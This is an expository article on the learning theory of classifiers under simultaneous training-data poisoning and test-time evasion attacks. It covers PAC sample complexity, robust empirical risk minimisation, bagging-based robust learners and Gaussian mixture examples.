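# Simultaneous train and test robustness: what it costs to learn when both the training data and the test inputs are attacked

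## What does it mean to attack both the training data and the test inputs?

A classifier is a function that assigns labels to inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm, or learner, builds the classifier from labelled examples, and people then use it on new inputs. An adversary can interfere at both stages. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the adversary moves, adds, relabels or removes training examples before the learner sees them. For example, a spammer might plant mislabelled messages in the data used to train a spam filter. In a test-time attack, or evasion, the adversary makes a limited change to an input after training so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, someone might put stickers on a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car's classifier.

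Models of malicious training data go back to 1985. Test-time attacks also go back more than two decades, but they drew wide attention only after 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*). The two lines of work developed largely separately. The theory of simultaneous attacks is newer than either and takes its framework from the theory of ordinary learning.

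### Learning without an adversary

That framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution generates pairs of an input and a label, and the learner receives m independent draws from it. The learner is judged against a fixed class of classifiers, for instance all neural networks with a given architecture. With probability at least 1−δ, it must output a classifier whose error on fresh draws is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to the accuracy parameter ε, and "probably" refers to the confidence parameter δ, which allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

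The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner can give this guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution of inputs, so theorists call the bound distribution-free.

In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, and the learner's error has to fall below ε. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. Even the best classifier in the class may make many mistakes, and the learner's error only has to be within ε of that classifier's error.

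How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, in the class of intervals on a line, each classifier labels the points inside its interval positive and all others negative. Given two points, an interval can contain both, only the left one, only the right one or neither, which gives all four labellings. The class can't label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, although it has infinitely many members. A larger d requires more data because, when a class can produce every labelling of a set of points, the learner can't infer the labels of some of them from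 the labels of the others.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the exact form of the bound in the realizable setting. Up to a constant factor, the learner needs

m ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. No learner can do with fewer in the worst case. The classical upper bound, which holds for any learner that picks a classifier consistent with the data, had an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d, and Hanneke removed it with a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. In the agnostic setting the denominator becomes ε², a classical rate that Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, take as their starting point. To halve ε, a learner needs about twice the data in the realizable setting and four times the data in the agnostic one.

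The second term of the formula accounts for unlucky samples. Suppose that two classifiers in the class agree everywhere except on a region that holds a fraction ε of the inputs. All m training examples miss this region with probability (1−ε)^m, or roughly e^(−εm), and the learner then has to guess which classifier is right. Without an adversary, the learner can always bring this probability below δ by collecting more data, until m reaches about log(1/δ)/ε.

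### Adding an attack at test time

The standard way to describe a test-time attack is to give each input x a perturbation set, which is the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives the usual example for images, where the set contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. More generally, the set is a ball around x, and its radius is the test radius r₂. The input dimension n is the number of coordinates of an input, such as the number of pixels in an image. It can differ widely from d, which is a property of the class rather than of the data.

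The robust loss of a classifier h at radius r is the probability that a random input x, with label y, has some point z within distance r of it where h(z) ≠ y. At r = 0, this is the ordinary error. R*(r) is the smallest robust loss that any classifier in the class achieves on the clean distribution.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label turns from negative to positive at 0.5, and the class consists of thresholds. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has no ordinary error, but its robust loss at radius 0.1 is 0.2, because the adversary can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the threshold. No other threshold does better, so R*(0.1) = 0.2. The robust loss could reach zero only if the data left a gap around the threshold. The distance between the data and the decision boundary is called the margin. The realizable setting, which here means R*(r₂) = 0, is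 therefore a stronger assumption than in ordinary learning.

The natural way to learn against such an adversary is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). The learner counts a training example as an error if any allowed perturbation makes the classifier get it wrong, and chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest errors. In practice, engineers use adversarial training. They search for damaging perturbations of the training examples and train the network to classify the perturbed examples correctly as well as the originals. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training as a heuristic version of RERM.

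RERM is a proper learner, which means its output always belongs to the given class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members of the class. Restricting to proper learners does little harm in ordinary learning, but with an adversary at test time, there are classes of VC dimension 1 and perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails. Improper learners can still succeed in these cases. In 2026 Montasser, followed closely by Hanneke and Shaeiri, proved that in the distribution-free worst case they need at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning does.

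### Two ways to measure corrupted data

Training data can go wrong in more ways than a single test input can, and two distances between distributions cover the main cases.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A bound of η on this distance allows the adversary to replace a fraction η of the data with anything. For finite samples, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) states that an adversary who inspects the sample and replaces up to a fraction η of it with arbitrary points can produce every data set within total variation distance η of the original, and no others. The adversary can also delete a fraction η of the examples without exceeding this bound.

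The W∞ distance, a member of the Wasserstein family, bounds how far the data may move. Two distributions lie within W∞ distance r of each other if the first can be turned into the second without moving any probability mass further than r. Under this bound, the adversary may change every example, but only slightly.

A change to the data that is small in total variation distance can be large in W∞ distance, and vice versa. Suppose a thousand thermometer readings all lie between 20 and 21 degrees. If someone replaces one of them with 500, the total variation distance between the old and new data is 0.001, but the W∞ distance is at least 479, because a reading of at most 21 has to move to 500. If a faulty calibration instead raises every reading by 0.01, the W∞ distance is 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, if no new reading equals an old one.

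Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give a practical example of the second kind of corruption. Hospitals image tissue samples differently, so when a classifier trained on one hospital's slides is used at another, every slide differs in a small, systematic way, with no outliers. Statisticians use medians and similar estimators to guard against arbitrary outliers, because a few can ruin the sample mean. But Chao and Dobriban prove that when every observation can shift, with a Wasserstein distance limiting the average squared movement, the sample mean is exactly optimal for estimating the centre of a normal distribution, whatever the size of the shift.

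*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) showed that, under technical conditions, the expected loss when an adversary moves each input by up to r equals the largest expected loss over all distributions within W∞ distance r of the clean one, with labels unchanged. We can therefore describe an evasion attack as a shift of the whole test distribution and use W∞ to measure both it and a small shift of the training data.

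### Which label counts after the attack

After the adversary moves x to a new point, we can compare the classifier's output with the true label of x or with the true label of the new point, and this choice matters a great deal.

Corrupted-input risk uses the label of the original input, on the view that the adversary has damaged the input and the classifier should still predict the original label. Error-region risk treats the perturbed input as a new input and uses its own true label, so the adversary succeeds only by moving the input to a point where the classifier's prediction differs from the true label.

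In the earlier example of the line with the true threshold at 0.5, the input 0.55 is labeled positive, and the adversary moves it to 0.45. A classifier with the correct threshold then outputs "negative". This is an error under corrupted-input risk, because 0.55 is positive, but not under error-region risk, because 0.45 is negative. A classifier with its threshold at 0.4 outputs "positive" everywhere within 0.1 of the original input, so it makes no error under corrupted-input risk, but its output at 0.45 is an error under error-region risk. The two risks therefore rank the classifiers in opposite order on this input.

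Corrupted-input risk and error-region risk can disagree completely. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021) consider parity functions, which label a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so against an adversary who can flip one bit, the true function has a corrupted-input risk of 1 but an error-region risk of 0. Under the uniform distribution, a constant function, which ignores its input, has a lower corrupted-input risk of 1/2.

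The two notions coincide when the true label never changes within the test radius. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, expect this condition to hold for images and speech, where a small enough perturbation doesn't change how a person judges the input. The condition fails for mathematical examples such as the uniform distribution on a cube or a sphere, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between classes. Pydi and Jog observe that the corrupted-input risk can reach zero only if the two classes of inputs lie at least twice the radius apart.

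A learner can compute corrupted-input risk on its training sample because this requires only the labels it already has, and RERM and the robust loss R*(r) are based on this notion. To evaluate error-region risk, the learner would need the true labels of points outside the sample. However, a perfect classifier has zero error-region risk at any radius, so "error at most ε" remains a sensible target however strong the adversary is. Under corrupted-input risk, that target may be impossible for any classifier to meet, so the fair comparison is with R*(r₂).

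### Train-and-test robustness

*Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* (Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) covers both attacks in one definition by treating each as a distribution shift. The learner never sees the clean distribution P*. The adversary first picks a corrupted distribution P̃ within distance r₁ (the training radius) of P*. The learner draws m independent examples from P̃ and outputs a classifier ĥ. The adversary, who may look at ĥ, then picks a test distribution within distance r₂ of P*.

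The learner is train-and-test robust if, with probability at least 2/3,

robust loss of ĥ at radius r₂ ≤ (1+α) · R*(r₂) + ε,

where α is a constant. The learner may know the two radii, the class and the loss, and sometimes also a family of distributions to which P* belongs. Awasthi and colleagues allow different distances for the two stages. For classification they work mainly with W∞ shifts of the inputs, which leave the labels in place, so their robust loss is a corrupted-input risk.

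The training shift and the test shift both start from P*. They can point in opposite directions, so the test data may be as far as r₁ + r₂ from the data the learner trained on. The benchmark, R*(r₂), is for a classifier chosen with full knowledge of P*, so it reflects only the test-time attack. Awasthi and colleagues call this benchmark the strong oracle.

A benchmark this strong can be unreachable. Suppose that the test inputs are clean (r₂ = 0) and that r₁ = 0.1. In one possible world, the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the label turns positive at 0.5, and the adversary moves every training input 0.1 to the right. In another, the inputs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1, the label turns positive at 0.6, and the adversary does nothing. The learner receives the same data in both. The correct labels differ between the two worlds for inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which are a tenth of the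 total, so any classifier has an error of at least 0.05 in one of the worlds. The benchmark R*(0) is 0 in both, so no learner can guarantee an error within a constant factor of it, however much data it has.

If the adversary also has a test radius of 0.1, the benchmark rises to 0.2 in both worlds, as in the earlier example. A learner that puts its threshold at 0.55 has a robust loss of exactly 0.2 in each. The training-time attack then adds no loss beyond the benchmark, because the test-time attack already spoils the inputs near the boundary for every learner. The measured difficulty of the double attack therefore depends on the benchmark as well as on the adversary.

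For cases like the first, Awasthi and colleagues offer a second benchmark, the weak oracle, which has to work from P̃ just as the learner does. It takes every clean distribution in the family that the adversary could have turned into P̃, adds every test shift of each, and picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over all of them. A learner with unlimited data and computing time can always match the weak oracle, but matching it does not guarantee that the error is small. A learner that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, and a learner that meets the weak one competes with the strong oracle at a slightly larger radius.

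### Hybrid attacks

Diochnos and colleagues define the problem in terms of a hybrid attack, which is a pair of coordinated algorithms, a poisoning attacker A₁ and an evasion attacker A₂. A clean sample of m examples is drawn from a distribution D and labelled by a true concept c that belongs to the class. A₁ has access to D, c and the sample, which it alters within its budget. It also passes information, called the "state", to A₂. The learner receives only the altered sample and outputs a classifier h. A fresh input x is then drawn from D, and A₂, which has access to D, c, h and the state, replaces x with a point at most r₂ away.

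A₁ has to prepare for the attack before h exists and without knowing the test input. The note adds little if A₂ has unlimited computing power, because c and h already determine the best way to move x. The combination is dangerous because A₁ can arrange for h to have an error region that A₂ can reach.

A class is PAC learnable under a given set of hybrid attacks if one learner, with some finite sample complexity, keeps the adversarial risk at or below ε with probability at least 1−δ, for every concept, every distribution under consideration and every pair of attackers in the set. This reduces to the definition for evasion alone if A₁ does nothing, and to the definition for poisoning alone if A₂ does nothing. Either notion of risk can be used. Diochnos and colleagues choose error-region risk, under which the true concept has no error at any radius, so they can require the learner's risk to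 be at most ε without comparing it to a benchmark such as R*(r₂).

The poisoning in their main result looks mild. A₁ only removes a fraction η (the corruption rate) of the examples, and every example the learner receives is genuine and correctly labelled. Even so, they prove that some classes of finite VC dimension become unlearnable, however much data the learner receives.

The table sets the moves of the two models next to each other.

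| | Train-and-test robustness | Hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clean distribution P* | Clean sample of m examples from D, with labels from c |
| Adversary's first move | Shifts P* to P̃, at most r₁ away | Alters the sample; in the main result, removes a fraction η |
| Adversary's knowledge at that moment | P*, but not the examples that the learner will draw | D, c and the sample itself |
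| Learner's move | Draws m examples from P̃, outputs ĥ | Takes the altered sample, outputs h |
| Adversary's second move | Shifts P* by at most r₂, knowing ĥ | Moves each test input by at most r₂, knowing D, c, h and the state |
| Label that counts | That of the original input | That of the perturbed input |
| Target for the learner | (1+α) · R*(r₂) + ε | ε |
| Required probability of success | At least 2/3 | At least 1−δ |

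The papers use conflicting symbols. Awasthi and colleagues write δ₁ and δ₂ for the radii r₁ and r₂, and η(δ) for the smallest robust loss, R*(r). Diochnos and colleagues write b for the test radius and λ for the fraction of examples that the poisoner removes. Below, δ always means the permitted probability of failure, and η always means the corruption rate.

### The price of a second attack

A learner facing both attacks might need more samples, with m growing faster than (d + log(1/δ))/ε. It might need a larger margin, in which case it would match the best robust loss at some radius larger than r₂ and do well only on data that lie farther from the decision boundary. Or some error might remain no matter how much data it has, as in the two indistinguishable worlds on the line. Poisoning alone causes the error in that example, so severe harm under both attacks doesn't show that combining them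 caused it. To determine that, one must first know how much harm each attack does alone.

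## How many examples does robustness at test time alone require?

With clean training data and under corrupted-input risk, requiring robustness at test time multiplies the number of examples needed in the distribution-free worst case by at most a constant. Before the 2026 proofs of this, the best bound that covered every class and every perturbation set could grow exponentially with d, because the obvious way to learn robustly can fail and the first general method to replace it used more examples than necessary.

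### Why choosing the most robust classifier can fail

In ordinary learning, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is safe once m is large compared with d, because every classifier in the class then has nearly the same error on the sample as on the whole distribution. This property is called uniform convergence. RERM would be safe for the same reason if robust errors also converged uniformly. Whether they do depends on how many patterns of robust errors the class can produce on a set of examples, and this number can be far larger than we would expect from d.

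Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed this using a class built from k inputs so far apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. For every subset of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which labels everything positive except one point close to each input in the subset. No two classifiers share a negative point.

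This class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in all four ways, some classifier would have to label both negative. Both points would then belong to that classifier alone, so every other classifier would label both positive, and no classifier would give them different labels. Yet if the true label of all k inputs is positive, then for every subset of them there is a classifier that the adversary can fool on exactly that subset. The robust errors therefore form all 2^k patterns, and k can be as large as we like.

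To show that a sample of size m is not enough for any proper learner, Montasser and colleagues set k = 3m and keep only the classifiers that are vulnerable at exactly m of the inputs. They spread the data evenly over 2m of the inputs, all labelled positive. The classifier that is vulnerable only at the other m inputs has a robust loss of zero, so the problem is realizable. But the learner sees at most m of the 2m inputs that carry data, and a proper learner has to return a classifier with m vulnerable inputs. Even if none of these are in the sample, at least half of the inputs outside the sample carry data. Averaged over the possible choices of the 2m inputs, at least m/2 of the vulnerable inputs therefore carry data, which makes the robust loss at least 1/4. It follows that for some distribution the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combine the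 classes for all values of m into a single class that still has VC dimension 1 but that no proper learner can learn robustly from any finite sample.

Labeling everything positive is an easy solution outside the class. A majority vote among any three of the classifiers built for a given m does this, because at most one of the three is negative at any point.

### The exponential bound of 2019

Montasser and colleagues used voting to prove that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner runs RERM on many small groups of training examples, each of size on the order of d. It then uses boosting, which builds a vote step by step and concentrates on the points where earlier members did badly. The final vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example.

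The size of this vote depends on the dual VC dimension, d\*, which reverses the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible split into "positive" and "negative" votes occurs at some input. For linear classifiers, d\* is of the same order as d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

The 2019 learner needs on the order of d\* voters, each trained on about d examples, so about d·d\* training examples are enough to reconstruct the whole vote. A classifier that can be reconstructed from a small part of the sample and is right on the rest can't have merely memorised the data. This gives a sample complexity of about d·d\*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, plus the usual term log(1/δ)/ε. When d\* is exponential in d, so is the bound. Montasser and colleagues had no matching lower bound, so the exponential growth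 could have been inherent to the problem or specific to their method.

Robust learning can also be much easier than one would expect from d. Suppose the adversary may replace any input with any other. It can then make any classifier that uses both labels err on every example, so only the two constant classifiers can be useful. In the realizable setting, one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension.

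Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, therefore looked for a measure that depends on both the class and the perturbation sets. They found one that determines the realizable sample complexity up to logarithmic factors, and a learner that is optimal up to constants. They also conjectured that the measure is never much larger than d. The classical argument for ordinary learning did not help prove this, because it relies on the test input coming from the same distribution as the training inputs and so being interchangeable with them. An input chosen by the adversary is not interchangeable with the training inputs.

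The 2022 paper also shows a limit of learners that, like adversarial training, use only the perturbation sets of the training examples. In one example, each ambiguous point lies in the perturbation set of either a positive or a negative input, and the class allows any labeling of the ambiguous points. A learner given all the perturbation sets can label every such point correctly without any training data. A learner given only those of its training examples has to guess the remaining labels, and for some choice of the sets its expected robust loss is at least 1/6. The class has infinite VC dimension, so the example leaves open how well such learners do when d is finite.

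### Why a vote succeeds where a single classifier fails

Montasser proved in August 2026 that the exponential growth came from the method. The new learner uses bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It repeats the following steps N times:

1. Pick a whole number t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
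3. Run RERM on the drawn examples and keep the resulting classifier.

The output is the majority vote of the N classifiers. In the realizable setting, if N is of order d\* + log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1−δ the robust loss is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. The dual VC dimension d\* no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of RERM runs.

The vote works because it forces the adversary to fool many classifiers with the same perturbation. Suppose the adversary faces a single RERM classifier. Near almost every input there may be a point where this particular classifier is wrong, and the adversary, who knows the classifier, goes there. A classifier trained on another sample may be wrong near the same input too, but at a different point. To defeat the vote, the adversary needs a single point where at least half of the classifiers are wrong. In symbols, let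 ĥ_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S, and let z range over the allowed perturbations of x. The two quantities to compare are

average over x and S of max over z of 1[ĥ_S(z) ≠ y],

average over x of max over z of Pr_S[ĥ_S(z) ≠ y].

The upper line is the expected robust loss of a single RERM classifier, which may never approach zero. The lower line, where the adversary must choose z before the random sample S determines the classifier, does approach zero as the sample grows.

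To prove this, Montasser fixes a rule that sends each input to one of its allowed perturbations. Replacing every input with its image under the rule gives an ordinary learning problem whose VC dimension is still at most d. Every RERM classifier is correct on the images of its own training examples, because in the realizable setting it is correct on all their perturbations. Ordinary learning theory then shows that the square of the fraction of RERM classifiers that are wrong at the image of x, averaged over x, is at most a constant times d/m. This holds for any fixed rule, including the one that sends each x to the perturbation where the largest fraction of classifiers fail. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, then shows that at most a fraction of order d/m of the inputs have a perturbation that fools half the classifiers. The same argument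 doesn't work for a single classifier, because the most damaging rule would change with the sample.

The learner has only one sample, so bagging imitates fresh samples by redrawing from that sample. On average, each draw leaves out more than a third of the examples, and these can stand in for new inputs in the proof.

### Binomial bagging

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri published another, independently found method that achieves the same rate in the realizable setting, and they also settled the agnostic setting. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs RERM on those it keeps, and takes a vote over the possible outcomes. In its exact form, it runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample and returns the majority answer at each input.

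In the proof for the realizable setting, we remove one example from the sample, take the vote over all subsets of the other m − 1, and test it on every allowed perturbation of the removed example. We repeat this for each example and let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large the sample is. For each of the q failures, we fix one perturbed input, called the weak point, where the vote gives the wrong label.

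Any given example is missing from half of the 2^m subsets of the full sample, and these are exactly the subsets whose classifiers voted when that example was left out. That vote was wrong at the example's weak point, so at least half of those classifiers were wrong there. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore yield a classifier that is wrong at this weak point. This holds for each of the q weak points, so the average classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of them. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than q weak points, at least one subset in sixteen yields a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more.

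Such subsets also have to be rare. If a subset contains an example, its classifier labels every perturbation of that example correctly, including the weak point. A classifier that is wrong at some particular q/5 weak points must therefore come from a subset that omits all q/5 of the corresponding examples, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do so. There are also few patterns of errors to consider. Sauer's lemma, a standard result on VC dimension, states that a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns on q points, when q is at least d. (Here e ≈ 2.718.) Together, the two counts give

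1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

The power of two grows faster than the number of patterns, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. For example, with d = 1 and q = 60, there are at most 163 patterns, and each covers at most one subset in 4,096. Together they cover less than 4% of the subsets, which is below the required sixteenth. For every d, the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

This bound on removed examples extends easily to new ones. Suppose we draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random as the test example. At most 60d of the m + 1 are failures, so the expected robust loss of a vote trained on m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). For a class of VC dimension 2, this is below 1% when m = 12,000. The constant is too large to guide practice, but the bound has the right dependence on d and m.

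This argument avoids the obstacle to the classical one. The learner completes the vote before the adversary picks a perturbation, and an example counts as a failure if the vote is wrong on any of its perturbations. The proof therefore compares original examples, which are interchangeable even though the perturbed inputs are not.

A learner with small expected loss can still do badly on an occasional training sample. To get a guarantee with probability 1−δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote from the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take the majority of these votes. This gives a sample complexity of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as in ordinary learning.

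In the agnostic setting, a RERM classifier may be wrong on its own training examples, so an error no longer proves that the subset omitted an example. A simple majority also discards too much information. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep the fraction of classifiers that answer "positive" at each input, average these fractions over training sets of different lengths, and use a held-out third of the data to choose the cut-off above which the final answer is "positive". Writing k for d + log(1/δ), they show that the robust loss is at most

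R\*(r₂) + C·(√(R\*(r₂)·k/m) + k/m),

where C is a constant. If R\*(r₂) is zero, only the last term remains and the bound reduces to the realizable rate. In general, the learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of R\*(r₂). No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can't move the input at all.

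Hanneke and Shaeiri also identify classes for which a proper learner is enough. Suppose that, for some K, whenever classifiers from the class vote, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than one voter in K dissents. A learner can then replace the vote with that member, and the sample complexity is of order (K·d·log K + log(1/δ))/ε. The class on which proper learners fail violates this condition for every K, because a large enough vote among its classifiers has fewer than one dissenter in K at every relevant point, but no member of the class agrees with the majority at all of those points.

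### The cost in computing

Since 2019, the number of examples needed for robustness at test time has fallen to the level of ordinary learning, and the remaining burden is mostly computational. The table compares the three general methods, omitting constant factors.

| | Boosting (2019) | Bagging (August 2026) | Binomial bagging (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for each RERM run | About d examples | A random draw with replacement | Each example with probability 1/2 |
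| Examples, realizable | d·d\*/ε with a logarithmic factor, plus log(1/δ)/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Examples, agnostic | d·d\*/ε² with logarithmic factors, plus log(1/δ)/ε² | d/ε² with logarithmic factors, plus log(1/δ)/ε² | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| RERM runs, realizable | m^d | d\* + log(1/δ) | 2^m in the exact form; with random subsets, d\* + log(m/δ) for each training length |

Montasser proved that the dependence on d\* is unavoidable for learners that have access to the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner that runs RERM at most d\* − 1 times has robust loss above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the classifiers that RERM returns. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote among three classifiers that each minimise the training error achieves the optimal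 rate.

The proof uses a class in which, for any group of fewer than d\* classifiers, there are two points that every classifier in the group gives the same label, while every classifier outside the group labels one positive and the other negative. The class is so large that the perfectly robust classifier is almost always outside the group that RERM returns. The inputs form many separate blocks, and the class behaves the same way on each, except that a random shuffle decides which point plays which role. On a block missing from the training data, the learner can hardly tell which of the two points should be positive. The adversary moves positive test inputs to one and negative test inputs to the other, so the learner is wrong about half the time.

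How much this matters depends on the class. For linear classifiers d\* is about d, and for networks built from threshold units it is at most polynomial in d, so the number of runs stays moderate. But each RERM run may take a lot of computation, and for neural networks adversarial training only approximates RERM. The runs in both bagging methods are independent and can go in parallel, whereas boosting must train its classifiers one after another.

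### A gap of √n for a Gaussian mixture

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict this. It describes a learning problem in which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension n.

The data come from two overlapping clouds of points. A fair coin decides whether the label y is +1 or −1. The input is y·θ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √n, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The noise is normal and independent in each coordinate, with a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times n^(1/4). When n is large, the noise in any one coordinate can be much larger than the signal, but the learner can combine n coordinates. The adversary may change every coordinate of a test input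 by up to r₂.

An ordinary learner can use a single example (x, y) to estimate θ as w = y·x, then label new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w. This inner product adds up n weak signals that all point toward the correct label, while the noise partly cancels, so the error is at most 1% with high probability.

The adversary can push each coordinate against the sign of its weight in w, which shifts the inner product by r₂ times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the typical weight has size σ, mostly because of noise, so the shift is about r₂·σ·n, while the signal is only about n. If the learner averages over m examples, the noise in each weight falls to σ/√m, and the shift due to noise is small compared with the signal once m is well above r₂²σ². When σ is at the top of its range, this threshold is of order r₂²√n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples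 of this order is sufficient for a robust loss of at most 1%, as long as r₂ is at most 1/4. A single example is enough for robustness when r₂ is below about n^(−1/4)/4.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than averaging. If m is below a constant times r₂²√n/log n, the expected robust loss of any learner is at least (1 − 1/n)/2, hardly better than guessing. For the proof, they draw θ at random from a normal distribution. Given the data, new positive inputs then follow a normal distribution around some vector z̄, and new negative inputs follow the same distribution around −z̄. With few examples, every coordinate of z̄ is small. If none is larger than r₂, the adversary can subtract z̄ from every positive input and add it to every negative one, without knowing which classifier the learner has chosen. Both kinds of input then have the same distribution around the origin, so no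 classifier can tell them apart.

This result is consistent with the 2026 theorems, which compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest distribution for robust learning and show that the two sample sizes agree up to a constant. The sizes can still differ on a particular distribution. Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension n, so on the hardest distribution both ordinary and robust learners need about n/ε examples in the realizable setting. The Gaussian mixture is much easier for both, since an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust learner about √n. With 10,000 coordinates, and leaving out constants, that is 1 example for the ordinary learner and 100 for the robust learner, compared with 10,000 for either in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri likewise treat the gap between ordinary and robust learning as specific to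 the distribution. To find out how many examples a second attack adds on one family of distributions, we should therefore start from the number that the test-time attack alone requires on that family, which may be far below the worst case.

Even a small change in the distribution can remove the gap. In another model from the same paper, each coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need at least on the order of √n/log n examples for robust accuracy when r₂ is of order n^(−1/4). But rounding each coordinate of a test input to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a learner that does this needs only one example for robust accuracy too.

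### Where the extra Gaussian examples come from

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, worked out more exactly how many examples Gaussian mixtures require. They allow the noise to be correlated across coordinates and do not assume that the two classes lie far apart, though some classifier must do better than guessing. They measure the excess risk, which is the learner's robust loss minus the smallest robust loss any classifier could achieve.

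Their main idea is to let the adversary act first and see how much separation remains. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the two class centres lie at a distance a on either side of the origin, and the adversary can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of r₂, with r₂ smaller than a. The adversary's best move is to push the two classes straight towards each other, which leaves the centres at a distance of a − r₂ from the origin. The smallest possible robust loss equals the smallest ordinary loss on this narrower mixture. The excess risk is also the same as in ordinary learning on the narrower mixture, apart from lower-order factors, and is about

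e^(−(a − r₂)²/2) · n/m.

Dan and colleagues prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case over mixtures with the same remaining separation. The adversary thus slows learning only by narrowing the gap between the classes.

Without the adversary, the exponent would be −a²/2, so a robust learner needs about e^(a·r₂ − r₂²/2) times as many examples to reach the same excess risk. With a = 3 and r₂ = 1, the factor is about 12, and the best achievable loss rises from 0.13% to 2.3%. The factor stays constant if r₂ is at most about 1/a. It can become polynomial in n when a·r₂ reaches the order of log n, and exponential in n when a·r₂ reaches the order of n. The exponential case requires centres very far apart, where the ordinary excess risk is already almost zero, so a large factor doesn't always mean that robust learning needs many examples.

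How much separation the adversary can remove depends on the shape of the data as well as the distance between the centres. Dan and colleagues compare two mixtures with a = 6 that an ordinary learner would find equally easy, under an adversary who can change every coordinate by 6/√n. In the first, the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all n coordinates, so the adversary can remove it completely and every classifier has a robust loss of at least 1/2. In the second, the whole difference lies in one coordinate, and the adversary barely affects it when n is large.

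The same analysis shows that, with unlimited data, the averaging method of Schmidt and colleagues converges to the best ordinary classifier, which in general isn't the best robust one. Dan and colleagues estimate the class centres and the noise from the data, compute the adversary's best shift, subtract it, and then build the classifier. This classifier's excess risk goes to zero as the sample grows.

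### When the gap is exponential

On some distributions the difference is far larger than √n. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe a family of problems on which robust learning needs exponentially many examples in n, even though ordinary learning needs none.

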